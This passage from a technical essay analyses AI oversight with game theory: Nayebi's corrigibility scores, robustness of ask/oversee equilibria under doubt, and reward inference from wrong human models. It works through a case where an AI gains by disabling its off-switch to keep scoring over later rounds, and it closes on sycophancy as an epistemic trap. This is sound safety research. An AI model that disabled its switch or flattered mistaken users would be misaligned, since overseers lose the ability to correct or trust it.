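*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* turns a similar priority into numbers. The AI in Nayebi's design maximises a weighted sum of five scores, ranked in this order: deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact, and the task. The AI scores +1 for deference if it waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The task score lies between −B and B, and the gaps between the weights enforce the ranking.

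Suppose B is 1, the weights are 40, 15, 10, 4 and 1, and the impact score is either 0 or −1. Waiting then scores at least 40 − 10 − 4 − 1 = 25, and acting alone scores at most −40 + 10 + 1 = −29. Waiting therefore beats acting alone by at least 54, however often the human errs. An AI that maximises a learned version of the sum will still always wait if that version is always off by less than 27.

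Nayebi's theorem for a single round also allows for imperfect planning. The probability that the AI acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or makes a high-impact choice is at most

(planning error + 4 × learning error) × (1/54 + 1/14 + 1/2)

where 14 and 2 are the margins for truthfulness and low impact. With a planning error of 0.04 and a learning error of 0.01, the bound is 4.7 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the smallest margin, and the bound for failing to wait is only 0.15 percent. As written, the theorem measures planning error against the *true* utility, which assumes that the AI already behaves almost correctly. The argument also works if planning error is measured against the learned utility, with 2 in place of 4.

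The result depends on the learning error being small in every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the AI acts alone in one training example in a million, and the learned sum overvalues acting alone by 150. The mean-squared error is only about 0.02, but the true sum can never favour waiting by as much as 150, so the AI never waits. An AI trained to defer will produce few examples of acting alone, so large errors are most likely to go unnoticed in those cases.

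Over many rounds the design has a deeper problem, because an AI that scores points for deferring has something to lose by shutting down. Suppose the scores stop at shutdown, and the AI expects the human to press the button next round. Disabling the switch now would lose it about 100 points, but it could then go back to deferring and collect about 50 points a round, worth nearly 5,000 in a long game with a discount factor of 0.99.

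Nayebi's multi-round theorem rules out such trades by requiring every margin to exceed the most that could be gained in later rounds. Nayebi states that, in the most favourable case, suitable weights exist for discount factors (γ) below one third. The ranking makes this limit stricter. The smallest margin is less than the weight on low impact, and the larger weights above it raise a round's maximum score to more than 4.5 times that weight. The condition then holds only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 0.1. Overman and Bayati's gridworld used a discount factor of 0.99, well above this limit.

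Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when the discount factor is larger. Clipping each round's total to between −M and M does not solve the problem, because it also limits the margin to 2M, and once γ reaches one half, later rounds of a long game can be worth that much. The failure bound also grows by a factor of at least 1/γ each round, which is more than ten in the range where the theorem applies. A bound of 0.001 percent for the first round would exceed 100 percent by the sixth.

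Nayebi also proves that deference does not guarantee a good outcome. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything, a perfectly deferential AI gives her −2 every time. The single-round guarantee of benefit therefore assumes that the overseer stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown. The multi-round version is informative only if the worst expected task score in any safe history is at least B, the highest possible score.

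## How sure must each side be of the other?

Deference depends on expectations as well as payoffs. On the lava square, the AI has no reason to ask unless the human might be overseeing, and she has no reason to oversee unless the AI might ask. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that such expectations can collapse even when both players know the facts, know that the other knows them, and so on for many levels.

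### Confirming the confirmation

In the version of Rubinstein's game below, an AI and its overseer face a hazardous task. A player who takes a precaution alone bears the whole loss, unlike on the lava square. The payoffs are five times those in an example from Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Each entry gives the AI's payoff, then the overseer's.

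| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **AI asks** | −3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ask/oversee and play/trust are both strict equilibria, and both players prefer ask/oversee. If the other player takes their precaution with probability p, a player gains 2p − 3(1 − p) by taking their own, which is positive only when p is above 0.6.

The task might instead be routine, in which case taking a precaution lowers a player's payoff whatever the other does. The two kinds of task are equally likely, and only the AI can tell them apart. If the task is hazardous, the AI's computer automatically sends the overseer an alert. Her computer automatically confirms receipt, the AI's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to half of all messages.

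An overseer who has received no alert puts the probability that the task is routine at two thirds, so she trusts the AI. An AI that has sent an alert and received no confirmation knows that one of the two messages was lost. The probability that it was the alert is two thirds, because the confirmation could be lost only if the alert arrived. The AI therefore puts the probability that the overseer will oversee at one third at most, well below the 0.6 threshold, so it plays. An overseer who has received the alert but nothing further reasons the same way about the AI, as does each player at every later step, so nobody takes a precaution however many messages arrive.

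A more reliable connection doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million is lost, each player thinks their own last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. The chance that the other side will take a precaution never reaches one half.

Routine tasks are common in this game, so the doubt starts out large. Kajii and Morris describe a variation in which the payoffs in the table nearly always apply. The overseer sends the first message, and the only doubt is whether the AI is a type that has received exactly k messages and always plays the same action, perhaps because of a software fault. If k is 50 and one message in ten goes missing, this fault occurs about six times in a million, yet with the payoffs above it eliminates ask/oversee completely.

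An overseer who has received 49 or 50 messages believes the fault is at least 47 percent likely. She trusts, because trusting is better when that probability is above 40 percent. An AI that has received 49 or 51 messages believes it is at least 47 percent likely to be facing one of those overseers, so it plays. Repeating this reasoning shows that even an AI that has received no messages and has never been near the fault will play.

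### How much confidence an equilibrium needs

Game theorists call an event common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to that fact, and so on without end. In the email game, the messages never make the hazard common p-belief for any p above one half, because each player doubts whether the last message got through.

How sure each side must be of the other depends on the equilibrium. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is best whenever that player believes the others will play their part with probability at least p. The lowest such p is the player's threshold, and it may differ between players. Kajii and Morris calculate it from what the player would lose by choosing each alternative action when the others play their part, and the most the player could gain by choosing it when they don't. The threshold is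 the largest value of gain / (gain + loss) across these alternatives. For ask/oversee on the lava square, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 49.9, so each threshold is 0.002. For play/trust, each threshold is 0.998.

If it is common p-belief that the payoffs in the table apply, and p is at least as high as the thresholds, the players can keep to the equilibrium. Robustness to incomplete information is a stricter requirement. Every game that almost always has the same payoffs must have an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour, even if the remaining doubts form a chain like the one in the email game. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium is robust if the players' thresholds add up to less than 1. If each action is also strictly best at those probabilities, no other equilibrium of the game is robust. Beside the lava, the thresholds for ask/oversee add up to 0.004, so it is the only robust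 equilibrium.

A rare fault that makes the AI abandon its part can spread to nearly every case only if the two sides' thresholds add up to more than 1. Let p₁ be the AI's threshold and p₂ the human's. The human abandons her part only if she gives the fault a probability above 1 − p₂, so the cases in which she does so while facing a sound AI are at most p₂/(1 − p₂) times as likely as the fault. A sound AI may then abandon its part because it doubts her, and this step multiplies the probability by at most p₁/(1 − p₁). The fault can keep spreading only if the product of these two ratios is above 1, which is true exactly when p₁ + p₂ is above 1.

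In the email game, each ratio is 1.5, so a doubt can grow at every link in the chain. For ask/oversee beside the lava, each ratio is about 0.002, so a fault that makes the AI play instead of asking in 1 percent of cases can spread along the chain to only about another 0.002 percent of cases.

For play/trust each ratio is 499, so a doubt above 0.2 percent is enough to remove it. Suppose one AI in a million always asks. The first kind of overseer thinks there is a 1 in 491 chance that she is facing that AI, and the first kind of ordinary AI thinks there is the same chance that it is facing that overseer. A second kind of overseer thinks there is a 24 percent chance that she is facing that ordinary AI, and all the remaining AIs are certain they are facing her. Each of these probabilities is above 0.2 percent, so every player takes precautions. Play/trust would return if the AI that always asks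 became much rarer, but a longer chain of these kinds of players would remove it again.

In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the condition on thresholds is equivalent to risk dominance, a criterion from John Harsanyi and Selten. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the amounts that the two players would each lose by being the only one to switch actions, and it favours the equilibrium with the larger product. In the email game's table, the products are 4 for ask/oversee and 9 for play/trust, so play/trust is the robust equilibrium, although both players prefer ask/oversee. Beside the lava, the products are about 2,490 for ask/oversee and 0.01 for play/trust, so ask/oversee is robust.

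Because the thresholds are added, one player's low threshold can make up for the other's high one. If the human values the harm at 50 and the AI values it at only 0.15, their thresholds are 0.002 and 0.667. The sum is below 1, so ask/oversee is still robust.

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived risk dominance in a different way. In their global games, each player gets a slightly noisy reading of the payoffs. As the noise shrinks, the players end up choosing the risk-dominant action at almost every reading. The argument works only if, for each action, there are some readings at which that action is best whatever the other player does. The lava game has no such readings for asking, since asking is pointless if the human is certain to trust, however great the harm. A hard-coded rule that makes the AI ask at extremely high readings of the harm would supply them. The human would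 then oversee at slightly lower readings, the AI would ask at slightly lower ones still, and so on down to a harm of 0.2.

In global games, one natural kind of doubt leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. Kajii and Morris point out that this result is weaker than robustness, because a robust equilibrium must survive every kind of doubt.

### Why the best shared outcome survives

Extra actions can raise the thresholds. In the three-action game from Myerson, where each player has a ruinous third action, ask/oversee is worth 1 to each player and the other two equilibria are worth less. If the human takes her ruinous action, the AI gets −9 from asking and −7 from playing. This possibility raises each player's threshold to 2/3. The two thresholds then sum to more than 1, so the theorem about thresholds no longer applies.

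*Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (Ui, 1998) gives a condition that does cover this case. If a single outcome maximises the potential, that outcome is robust to doubts about whether a player is a committed type, who always takes the same action. In a common-payoff game, this is the best joint outcome.

The proof uses the highest value of the potential, G\*, the second highest, G′, and the lowest, G″. With probability 1 − ε, every player has the payoffs in the table. Otherwise, at least one player is a committed type.

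Of all the ways the uncommitted types could behave, the one with the highest expected potential, V, is an equilibrium. When an uncommitted player changes strategy alone, their expected payoff changes by exactly as much as the expected potential, which is already as high as it can be.

V must be at least as high as it would be if every uncommitted type simply played their part in the best outcome. That would give G\* with probability 1 − ε, and G″ at worst the rest of the time, so

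V ≥ (1 − ε)G\* + εG″

Now let μ be the probability that the players reach the best outcome in this equilibrium. Every other outcome has a potential of at most G′, so

V ≤ μG\* + (1 − μ)G′

Combining the two inequalities gives Ui's bound:

μ ≥ 1 − ε(G\* − G″)/(G\* − G′)

Beside the lava, G\* is −0.2, G′ is −50 and G″ is −50.1, so the fraction is 49.9/49.8, or about 1.002. If committed types appear in 1 percent of cases, the players still ask and oversee almost 99 percent of the time in some equilibrium. In Myerson's game, the fraction is 10, so the corresponding figure is 90 percent.

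The table applies the bound to hazards of different sizes, with the usual penalties of 0.1 for asking and for overseeing.

| Penalty for harm | Each player's threshold for ask/oversee | Best joint outcome | Least frequency of that outcome when ε is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002 | Ask/oversee | 99.0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | Ask/oversee | 98.9% |
| 0.201 | 0.498 | Ask/oversee | No guarantee |
| 0.15 | 0.667 | Play/trust | 98.0% |

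In the third row, either player would lose 0.101 by unilaterally switching away from ask/oversee, a slightly larger margin than play/trust has beside the lava. The bound is still useless, because the guarantee depends on the gap between the best and second-best joint outcomes, which is only 0.001, and not on this margin.

In the last row, both players value the harm at 0.15. Ask/oversee is still a strict equilibrium, so it survives small payoff errors and small independent slips, but play/trust is now the robust outcome. If 0.15 is the right value, play/trust is also the better outcome, since the two precautions together lower the payoff by 0.2 to avert a harm of 0.15. But suppose the harm to the human is really 50 and a faulty reward has taught both players to act as if it were 0.15. By the same theorem, play/trust is still the robust outcome, even though it means walking into the lava.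 The robust outcome is the one with the highest shared payoff, even when that payoff leaves out most of the harm.

Ui's theorem also shows only that a suitable equilibrium exists. Players who have settled into play/trust may stay there if the doubts in their game don't form a chain that leads them to switch.

Ui left open whether allowing only committed types gives a different standard from allowing a few players to have any payoffs at all. Morris and Ui (2026) report in *Incomplete Information Robustness* that Satoru Takahashi has since shown that the two standards can differ, and that Kym Pram has shown that they agree if players in the nearby games can correlate their actions. The question doesn't matter for the lava square, because the theorem about thresholds covers both kinds of doubt.

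Morris and Ui also extend the theorem to models in which the players are uncertain from the start, which would include an oversight game where either side might have noticed a hazard the other missed. They find that a Nash equilibrium may be too narrow a prediction for such games. In their opening example, two players want to match each other's actions in one state and to differ in the other. They know only that the two states are equally likely, so each expects a payoff of one half whatever they do. In a nearby game built like the email game, a chain of inferences leads them to the right combination almost every time, although neither learns which state they are in. No Nash equilibrium of the original model resembles this behaviour.

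This problem does not arise in potential games where one side's precaution makes the other's more worthwhile, provided a single equilibrium maximises the expected potential. With the original penalties, the lava square meets the first condition even if the players are unsure whether there is any lava. If one pair of strategies is best for both players across all the possibilities, that pair is robust.

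### Doubts that can justify almost anything

In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) question refinements altogether by assuming that an analyst's model is only approximately right. They call an equilibrium near strict if it is the limit of strict equilibria in games ever closer to the model. Strict equilibria pass all the standard refinement tests, so an analyst with any doubt about the model should hesitate to reject a near-strict one.

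If any entry in a payoff table may be slightly wrong, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is strict in some nearby table. The proof adds a small bonus to everyone's payoff at that outcome. On the lava square without penalties for precautions, a bonus of 0.001 at play/trust makes it strict, even though Selten's trembling-hand test rules it out in the original table.

Small payoff errors have less effect in a game with several steps. In van Damme's threat game, the overseer gets 1 if she lets a solo action stand and 0 if she shuts the AI down, so no small change to those payoffs would make her want to carry out her threat.

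The overseer's doubt about the AI can make her threat credible. Suppose a small fraction of AIs have a fault that always makes them act alone, and the overseer gets −10 if she lets a faulty AI's action stand. Sound AIs wait, so any AI that acts alone is faulty, and she shuts it down. This remains a strict equilibrium however rare the fault is. Fudenberg and colleagues give a similar example and prove that, under doubts of this kind, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is near strict.

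The proof relies on one player knowing something that affects another player's payoff. Fewer equilibria qualify if each player's private information concerns only their own payoffs and is independent of the other players' information. The threat then fails, because the overseer prefers to let the action stand whoever took it. The proof's assumption is often the more realistic one for oversight, since a fault in an AI usually changes what its overseer should do.

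Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) assume only that the players are rational, not that they have reached an equilibrium. A standard procedure in such cases is to delete every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that has become weakly dominated as a result, and so on. Dekel and Fudenberg prove that if there are small doubts about payoffs, only the first round of this procedure is still justified. After that, the analyst may delete only strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

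This is because players know their own payoffs, so they can avoid their own weakly dominated strategies. A second round of eliminating such strategies also requires confidence that everyone else has avoided theirs. If that round relies on a tie, a slight doubt about the others' payoffs can reverse its result.

This weaker procedure still selects ask/oversee under Tong's rule, which penalises overseeing only if the AI asks. Overseeing weakly dominates trusting, so the first round deletes trusting. If the human oversees, the AI gets −0.2 from asking and −50 from playing. Asking therefore remains better even if the AI slightly doubts that she will oversee, and the second round deletes playing. With the original penalties, neither player has a dominated action, so the procedure deletes nothing.

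Weinstein and Yildiz reach the most sweeping negative conclusion, which concerns rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where the others' actions are themselves best responses to some belief, and so on. They prove that, for any player's rationalizable action in a model with finitely many types and any number of levels of belief, some other model contains a player whose beliefs are almost the same as the original player's at all of those levels, but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one.

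They illustrate this with two versions of the email game. In the first, the alternative to the hazardous task is a routine one, and nobody takes a precaution. In the second, the alternative is an emergency in which a precaution is best whatever the other player does. In both versions, the AI's computer sends an alert only if the task is hazardous, and half of all messages go missing.

In the second version, an overseer who receives no alert assigns an emergency a probability of two thirds, so she oversees. The same chain of reasoning now leads every player to take the precaution. After a thousand messages, an overseer in either version knows that the task is hazardous, knows that the AI knows it, and so on for a thousand levels, yet she trusts the AI in the first version and oversees it in the second.

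A refinement therefore adds no prediction that is robust to small errors in beliefs. If it selects ask/oversee beside the lava, there is a nearby model in which playing is the AI's only rationalizable action, and there the refinement has to select playing. The robust predictions are exactly those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. On a safe square, that is enough to predict play/trust, since neither precaution is ever worthwhile. Beside the lava, all four actions are rationalizable, so the analyst cannot rule out even an AI that asks while the human trusts. (Weinstein and Yildiz later extended the result to infinitely repeated games, and some well-known economic mechanisms are sensitive to beliefs in a similar way.)

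### Which doubts count as small?

In the lava example, Kajii and Morris's theorem rules out every outcome except ask/oversee, while Weinstein and Yildiz's rules out none. The results are consistent because they use different standards.

| | Doubts that count as small | What has to survive | What is left beside the lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kajii and Morris | Other payoffs are unlikely before anyone learns anything | Nearly the same behaviour, in some equilibrium of every nearby game | Ask/oversee |
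| Fudenberg and colleagues | The same | The equilibrium, in at least one sequence of nearby games | Both strict equilibria |
| Dekel and Fudenberg | The same | The strategy, in at least one sequence of nearby games | All four actions |
| Weinstein and Yildiz | A player's beliefs are nearly right at many levels | The same prediction, in every nearby model | All four actions |

Adding doubts can only restore outcomes under the lenient standard (second and third rows) and can only remove them under the strict standard (first row). Fudenberg and colleagues' warning against rejecting play/trust too quickly is therefore compatible with Kajii and Morris's finding that play/trust is not robust.

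The first and last rows are both strict, and differ mainly in which games count as nearby. In both versions of the email game, a task with different payoffs has a probability of one half, so by Kajii and Morris's standard they are far from a game in which the hazard is common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz's standard treats them as close, because a player who has received many messages has almost the same beliefs as one for whom the hazard is common knowledge.

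Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that refinements regain their force if the analyst assigns a prior probability to each story. Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the two versions of the email game and one half to common knowledge, then finds that the overseer's knowledge extends through at least 20 levels. In either email game, only about one overseer in a million reaches that level, so the analyst should be almost certain that the hazard is common knowledge.

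The contrast is even greater for ask/oversee because its thresholds are low. Lost messages could undermine it only if lava were rare and more than 99.8 percent of messages went missing. Ten messages in a row would then arrive about once in 10²⁷ attempts, yet Weinstein and Yildiz would still count a player who had received all ten as having nearly the right beliefs.

They defend this standard by arguing that many real situations have no earlier stage at which such probabilities apply, and that people simply have beliefs, which the prior is a way to describe. How well this argument fits oversight depends on the deployment. A developer whose AI works with thousands of overseers can measure how often each side misjudges the other, so prior probabilities have a clear meaning and Kajii and Morris's standard is reasonable. In the first deployment of a new system, nobody has made such measurements,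 and the AI's expectations about its overseer may come from training data that has little to do with her.

Even economists who start from priors had two ways to measure closeness. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet's measure fixes the prior probabilities and varies what each player can tell apart. Kajii and Morris's measure fixes the players' possible types and varies the probabilities. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati, 2025) proves their conjecture that the two measures agree once the types are suitably matched. For two players, if the distance is a small ε on the second measure, it is at most 3ε on the first.

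On both measures, similar information leads to similar payoffs in approximate equilibria, and common p-belief is the right substitute for common knowledge. Kambhampati notes that if players had to optimise exactly, no change in information would be small enough to guarantee similar payoffs in every game.

High common p-belief can harm safety as well as help it. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives if, for each p below 1, the probability that the payoffs are common p-belief approaches 1 as the doubts shrink. In the email game, announcing a hazard on a screen that both sides can see each other watching would let ask/oversee survive. In the lava case, the same kind of announcement would also protect play/trust from the chains of doubt that would otherwise eliminate it.

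Weinstein and Yildiz also rely on a richness assumption, that for every action some conceivable payoffs make it best whatever the others do. Without it, the analyst may again be able to rule out some outcomes. Suppose the only conceivable departure from the lava payoffs is an AI that always asks. Then asking and overseeing is an equilibrium whatever the players believe, and some nearby beliefs make it the only one, while none do so for play/trust. But the assumption is hard to dismiss in practice, because either player may wonder whether the other has mistaken the lava for a safe square, where playing and trusting are best.

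Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, works out which predictions survive in multi-step games when the analyst relaxes only some assumptions about what the players know. In this framework, a refinement based on forward induction, in which players look for a rational plan behind a surprising move, survives small errors in beliefs. Under richness, the refinement rules nothing out, because every surprising move is rational under some conceivable payoffs.

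Wang also considers two players who choose at the same time but are unsure whether one can see the other's action first. Each player's Stackelberg action is the one they would choose if they moved first and the other player could see it. Whatever the players believe about who can see what, it is a robust prediction that each will choose either their own Stackelberg action or the best response to the other's.

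Beside the lava, this leaves only ask/oversee. If the human could see the AI's choice, the AI would ask, because the human would respond by overseeing. Likewise, if the AI could see the human's choice, the human would oversee, because the AI would respond by asking. Overman and Bayati's players choose simultaneously, which is why play/trust is subgame perfect. But if each player might be able to see the other's choice, play/trust is no longer a robust prediction, even when both are nearly certain that neither can.

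## What if the AI learns from a wrong model of the human?

Designers who cannot write down what a person wants can have the AI infer it from her behaviour. The inference depends on a model of how people act, and that model can be wrong even when the rest of the game is specified correctly.

### Actions that teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this problem as what researchers now call an assistance game. As in the off-switch game, both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Here the reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which the AI has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach.

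The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the human acts as if no AI were watching. The AI then works out which reward would make her actions the best available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that she can often do better by taking the AI into account. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

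Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the AI, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The AI would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the AI makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium, she therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the AI infers from that choice that θ is in that range.

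In an equilibrium of this kind, the human chooses actions partly for what they reveal, and the AI interprets them accordingly. The same game has another equilibrium with the code reversed, in which she makes two staples to signal that she wants paperclips. Reversing the code lowers the total only slightly, because her two items matter little beside the AI's 90, but a mismatch between their codes lowers it far more. If θ is 0.9 and she uses the ordinary code while the AI expects the reversed one, the total is 10.8 instead of 82.8.

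Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best pair of strategies does not solve this coordination problem, because nobody can program the human. Much of the later work has been about computation. Overman and Bayati cite AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helped effectively in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which the human's preferences change, and proves that learning has fundamental limits if an adversary can choose those preferences in response to earlier rounds.

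### When the human isn't teaching

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested mismatches between a human's behavior and a robot's model of her in a simulated kitchen. The human and the robot each add one ingredient at a time, or wait, and both score 1 if they make the dish she wants. In one case, she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If she acts to teach the robot which one, she adds tomatoes for soup and waits for a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot knows she would have added tomatoes for soup, so it can infer that she wants a sandwich.

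An experiment with three ingredients and four recipes varied both the human's behaviour and the behaviour the robot expected. One type of human was noisy, making errors in the same way as the Boltzmann human in the off-switch game.

| Simulated human | Success if the robot expects a rational teacher | Success if the robot's model is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy teacher | 96.1% | 96.9% |
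| Rational, not teaching | 74.3% | 69.8% |
| Noisy, not teaching | 35.7% | 48.4% |

The wrong model accounts for only 12.7 points of the fall from 100 to 35.7 percent. A robot with the correct model still succeeds only 48.4 percent of the time with a noisy human who isn't teaching, because her actions reveal so little. The 12.7-point figure is rough, since differences of a few points may be noise. In the third row, the robot with the wrong model did better than the one with the correct model, which should be impossible on average if the latter was playing a best response.

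Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people, most with technical backgrounds. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer. The experimenters had told participants which robot expected to be taught, yet many said they behaved similarly with both. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

If designers don't know whether people will teach the AI, it is safer to assume that they won't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call an AI literal if it assumes that the human simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if it assumes that she is teaching. They prove that a pedagogic AI with a literal human does worse than a literal AI with a human who teaches it. This follows because the human and the AI share a payoff. A literal AI is the best partner for a literal human, so a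 pedagogic AI can't improve on it. If the human instead tailors her actions to the literal AI, she can only raise the payoff.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make the opposite case. In their example, one block stands on top of another, and the human and then the AI add one block each. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the AI is initially 20 percent confident that the human wants A, and she places a block at the side. A literal AI reasons that she would always do this for A and half the time for B, so its confidence in A rises only to one third. It then puts its block on top, completing B. It would also have completed B if she had started on top. Neither first move gets her shape A, so a more rational human would do no better.

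A pedagogic AI takes a block at the side to mean that the human wants A, and a block on top to mean that she wants B. Signalling B this way loses nothing, since a human who wants B can start with either block. Lazarski and Fisac compute this convention in one round. They start from a human who ignores the AI, find the literal AI's response to her, then a human's best response to that AI, and finally the AI's best response to that human. They prove that this reaches an optimal equilibrium whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling loses nothing. In those cases, the computation is about as fast as planning for a known goal.

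The proof takes the limit as the human becomes perfectly rational, and the convention depends on the AI making occasional errors. A literal AI that never erred would build B whichever block the human placed, so she would have no reason to prefer either signal. Lazarski and Fisac therefore assume that the AI sometimes errs, which makes the side block slightly better for A and the top block slightly better for B. When their precision parameter for the AI is 1, the smaller of these advantages is 0.44, in a game where a finished shape is worth 2. When the parameter is 20, it is about 0.000003, and only a human extremely close to perfect rationality would act on it.

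The next table gives success rates calculated from their payoffs, with the AI initially 20 percent confident in A and correct to be so.

| | Literal AI | Pedagogic AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human not teaching** | 80% | 60% |
| **Human teaching** | 80% | 100% |

Teaching is never worse for the human here, so the strategy pair with a 100 percent success rate is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. The AI should nevertheless read her literally unless it expects more than half of people to teach, and it can't learn what people actually do from an equilibrium refinement. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pedagogic AI gives the human more control even if its model of her is inaccurate, because she can get either shape once she learns the convention. That is a good argument for an assistant someone uses every day, but it is weaker for a machine that mostly deals with strangers.

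### How far a small modelling error spreads

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of the human leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human's true behaviour. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it, and it is zero if the two always agree. The AI infers whichever reward makes the observed actions most likely under its model.

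Their first result is discouraging for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, yet the AI's estimate of her reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs a human with an extra tendency to choose actions within extremely narrow windows around the actions in the data. These windows barely affect the divergence because they are so narrow, but they contain every action the AI has seen. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since her bias would have to match the data set.

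The second result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as the parameters move away from the values that best explain an action, the explanation gets worse at an accelerating rate. A constant c measures how sharply. On average over data sets,

(inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

With plenty of data, the inferred reward fits the human's behaviour better under the wrong model than the true reward does. Its advantage can't exceed the divergence between the wrong model and the true one, because no model predicts her behaviour better than the true one. Because the fit is concave in the reward, a reward far from the inferred one would fit much worse, so the true reward must be close to the inferred one.

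The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so guaranteeing a reward ten times more accurate requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. If c is 2, a divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.1, and guaranteeing an error of 0.01 requires a divergence of 0.0001.

Ordinary behaviour can break the concavity condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best if a reward parameter is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Some of their more specific bounds are too loose to use, including one for a human who values the future less than the AI thinks. In a grid with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, a true factor of 0.97 gives a bound of 500 on the divergence. The parameter they were inferring lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9.

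Their experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the task, and small divergences went with small reward errors. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The reward error fell as they moved the AI's model in steps from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these players. This was a gentle test because the model moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a real modelling project might improve in some respects and get worse in others.

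Even a nearly accurate inferred reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments, small differences between the inferred reward and the true one can have large effects on behaviour, so they bound only the error in the reward itself.

### Options she never had

Some of an AI's errors about people are large but easy to miss. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies an AI that is wrong about which options the human was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

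The AI can even infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava, but her only routes home cross five or six squares of it, and she takes the one with five. The AI assumes that each square is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 to her, and that her probability of choosing a route rises exponentially with the route's total value. If it correctly models her two options, it becomes 73 percent confident that she dislikes lava. If it wrongly assumes she could have crossed zero, one or five squares, she seems to have chosen the worst route for someone who dislikes lava, and it becomes 99.5 percent confident that she *likes* lava. If she takes the same route again, its confidence rises to 99.997 percent.

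Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with an AI that knew the human's real options. Median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong belief often led to the same behaviour. In the worst class, mean regret was 2.059 and one case reached 24.7. In that class, the AI wrongly believed the best option was available to the human, and it also didn't know about some of the human's real options. When the AI instead knew about all the real options but also assumed some that didn't exist, mean regret was 0.228.

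When the best option was available to the person and the AI knew it was, errors did little harm on average. Assuming too few options lost 0.04, and assuming too many gained 0.04. Freedman and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds under certain conditions. They suggest assuming that people have many options, which makes the worst class of error less likely. An AI can also detect when someone does something it had assumed was impossible, and fall back on a safe default.

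### The least wrong model

More observations made the AI surer of its mistake about lava because the truth was not among the explanations it could consider. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk-Nash equilibrium for players who consider a set of models that may all be wrong. In this equilibrium, a player's behaviour generates data, and its beliefs settle on whichever model has the smallest KL divergence from the truth on that data. The behaviour is the best choice given those beliefs, so the player keeps generating the same kind of data. Unlike a player in a self-confirming equilibrium, a Berk-Nash player can be wrong even about things it sees regularly.

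*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are mistaken. The AI tries to win approval by either agreeing or giving an honest correction. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The AI's model has only one number, θ, which now stands for the chance that agreement wins approval. It assumes that honesty wins approval with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both.

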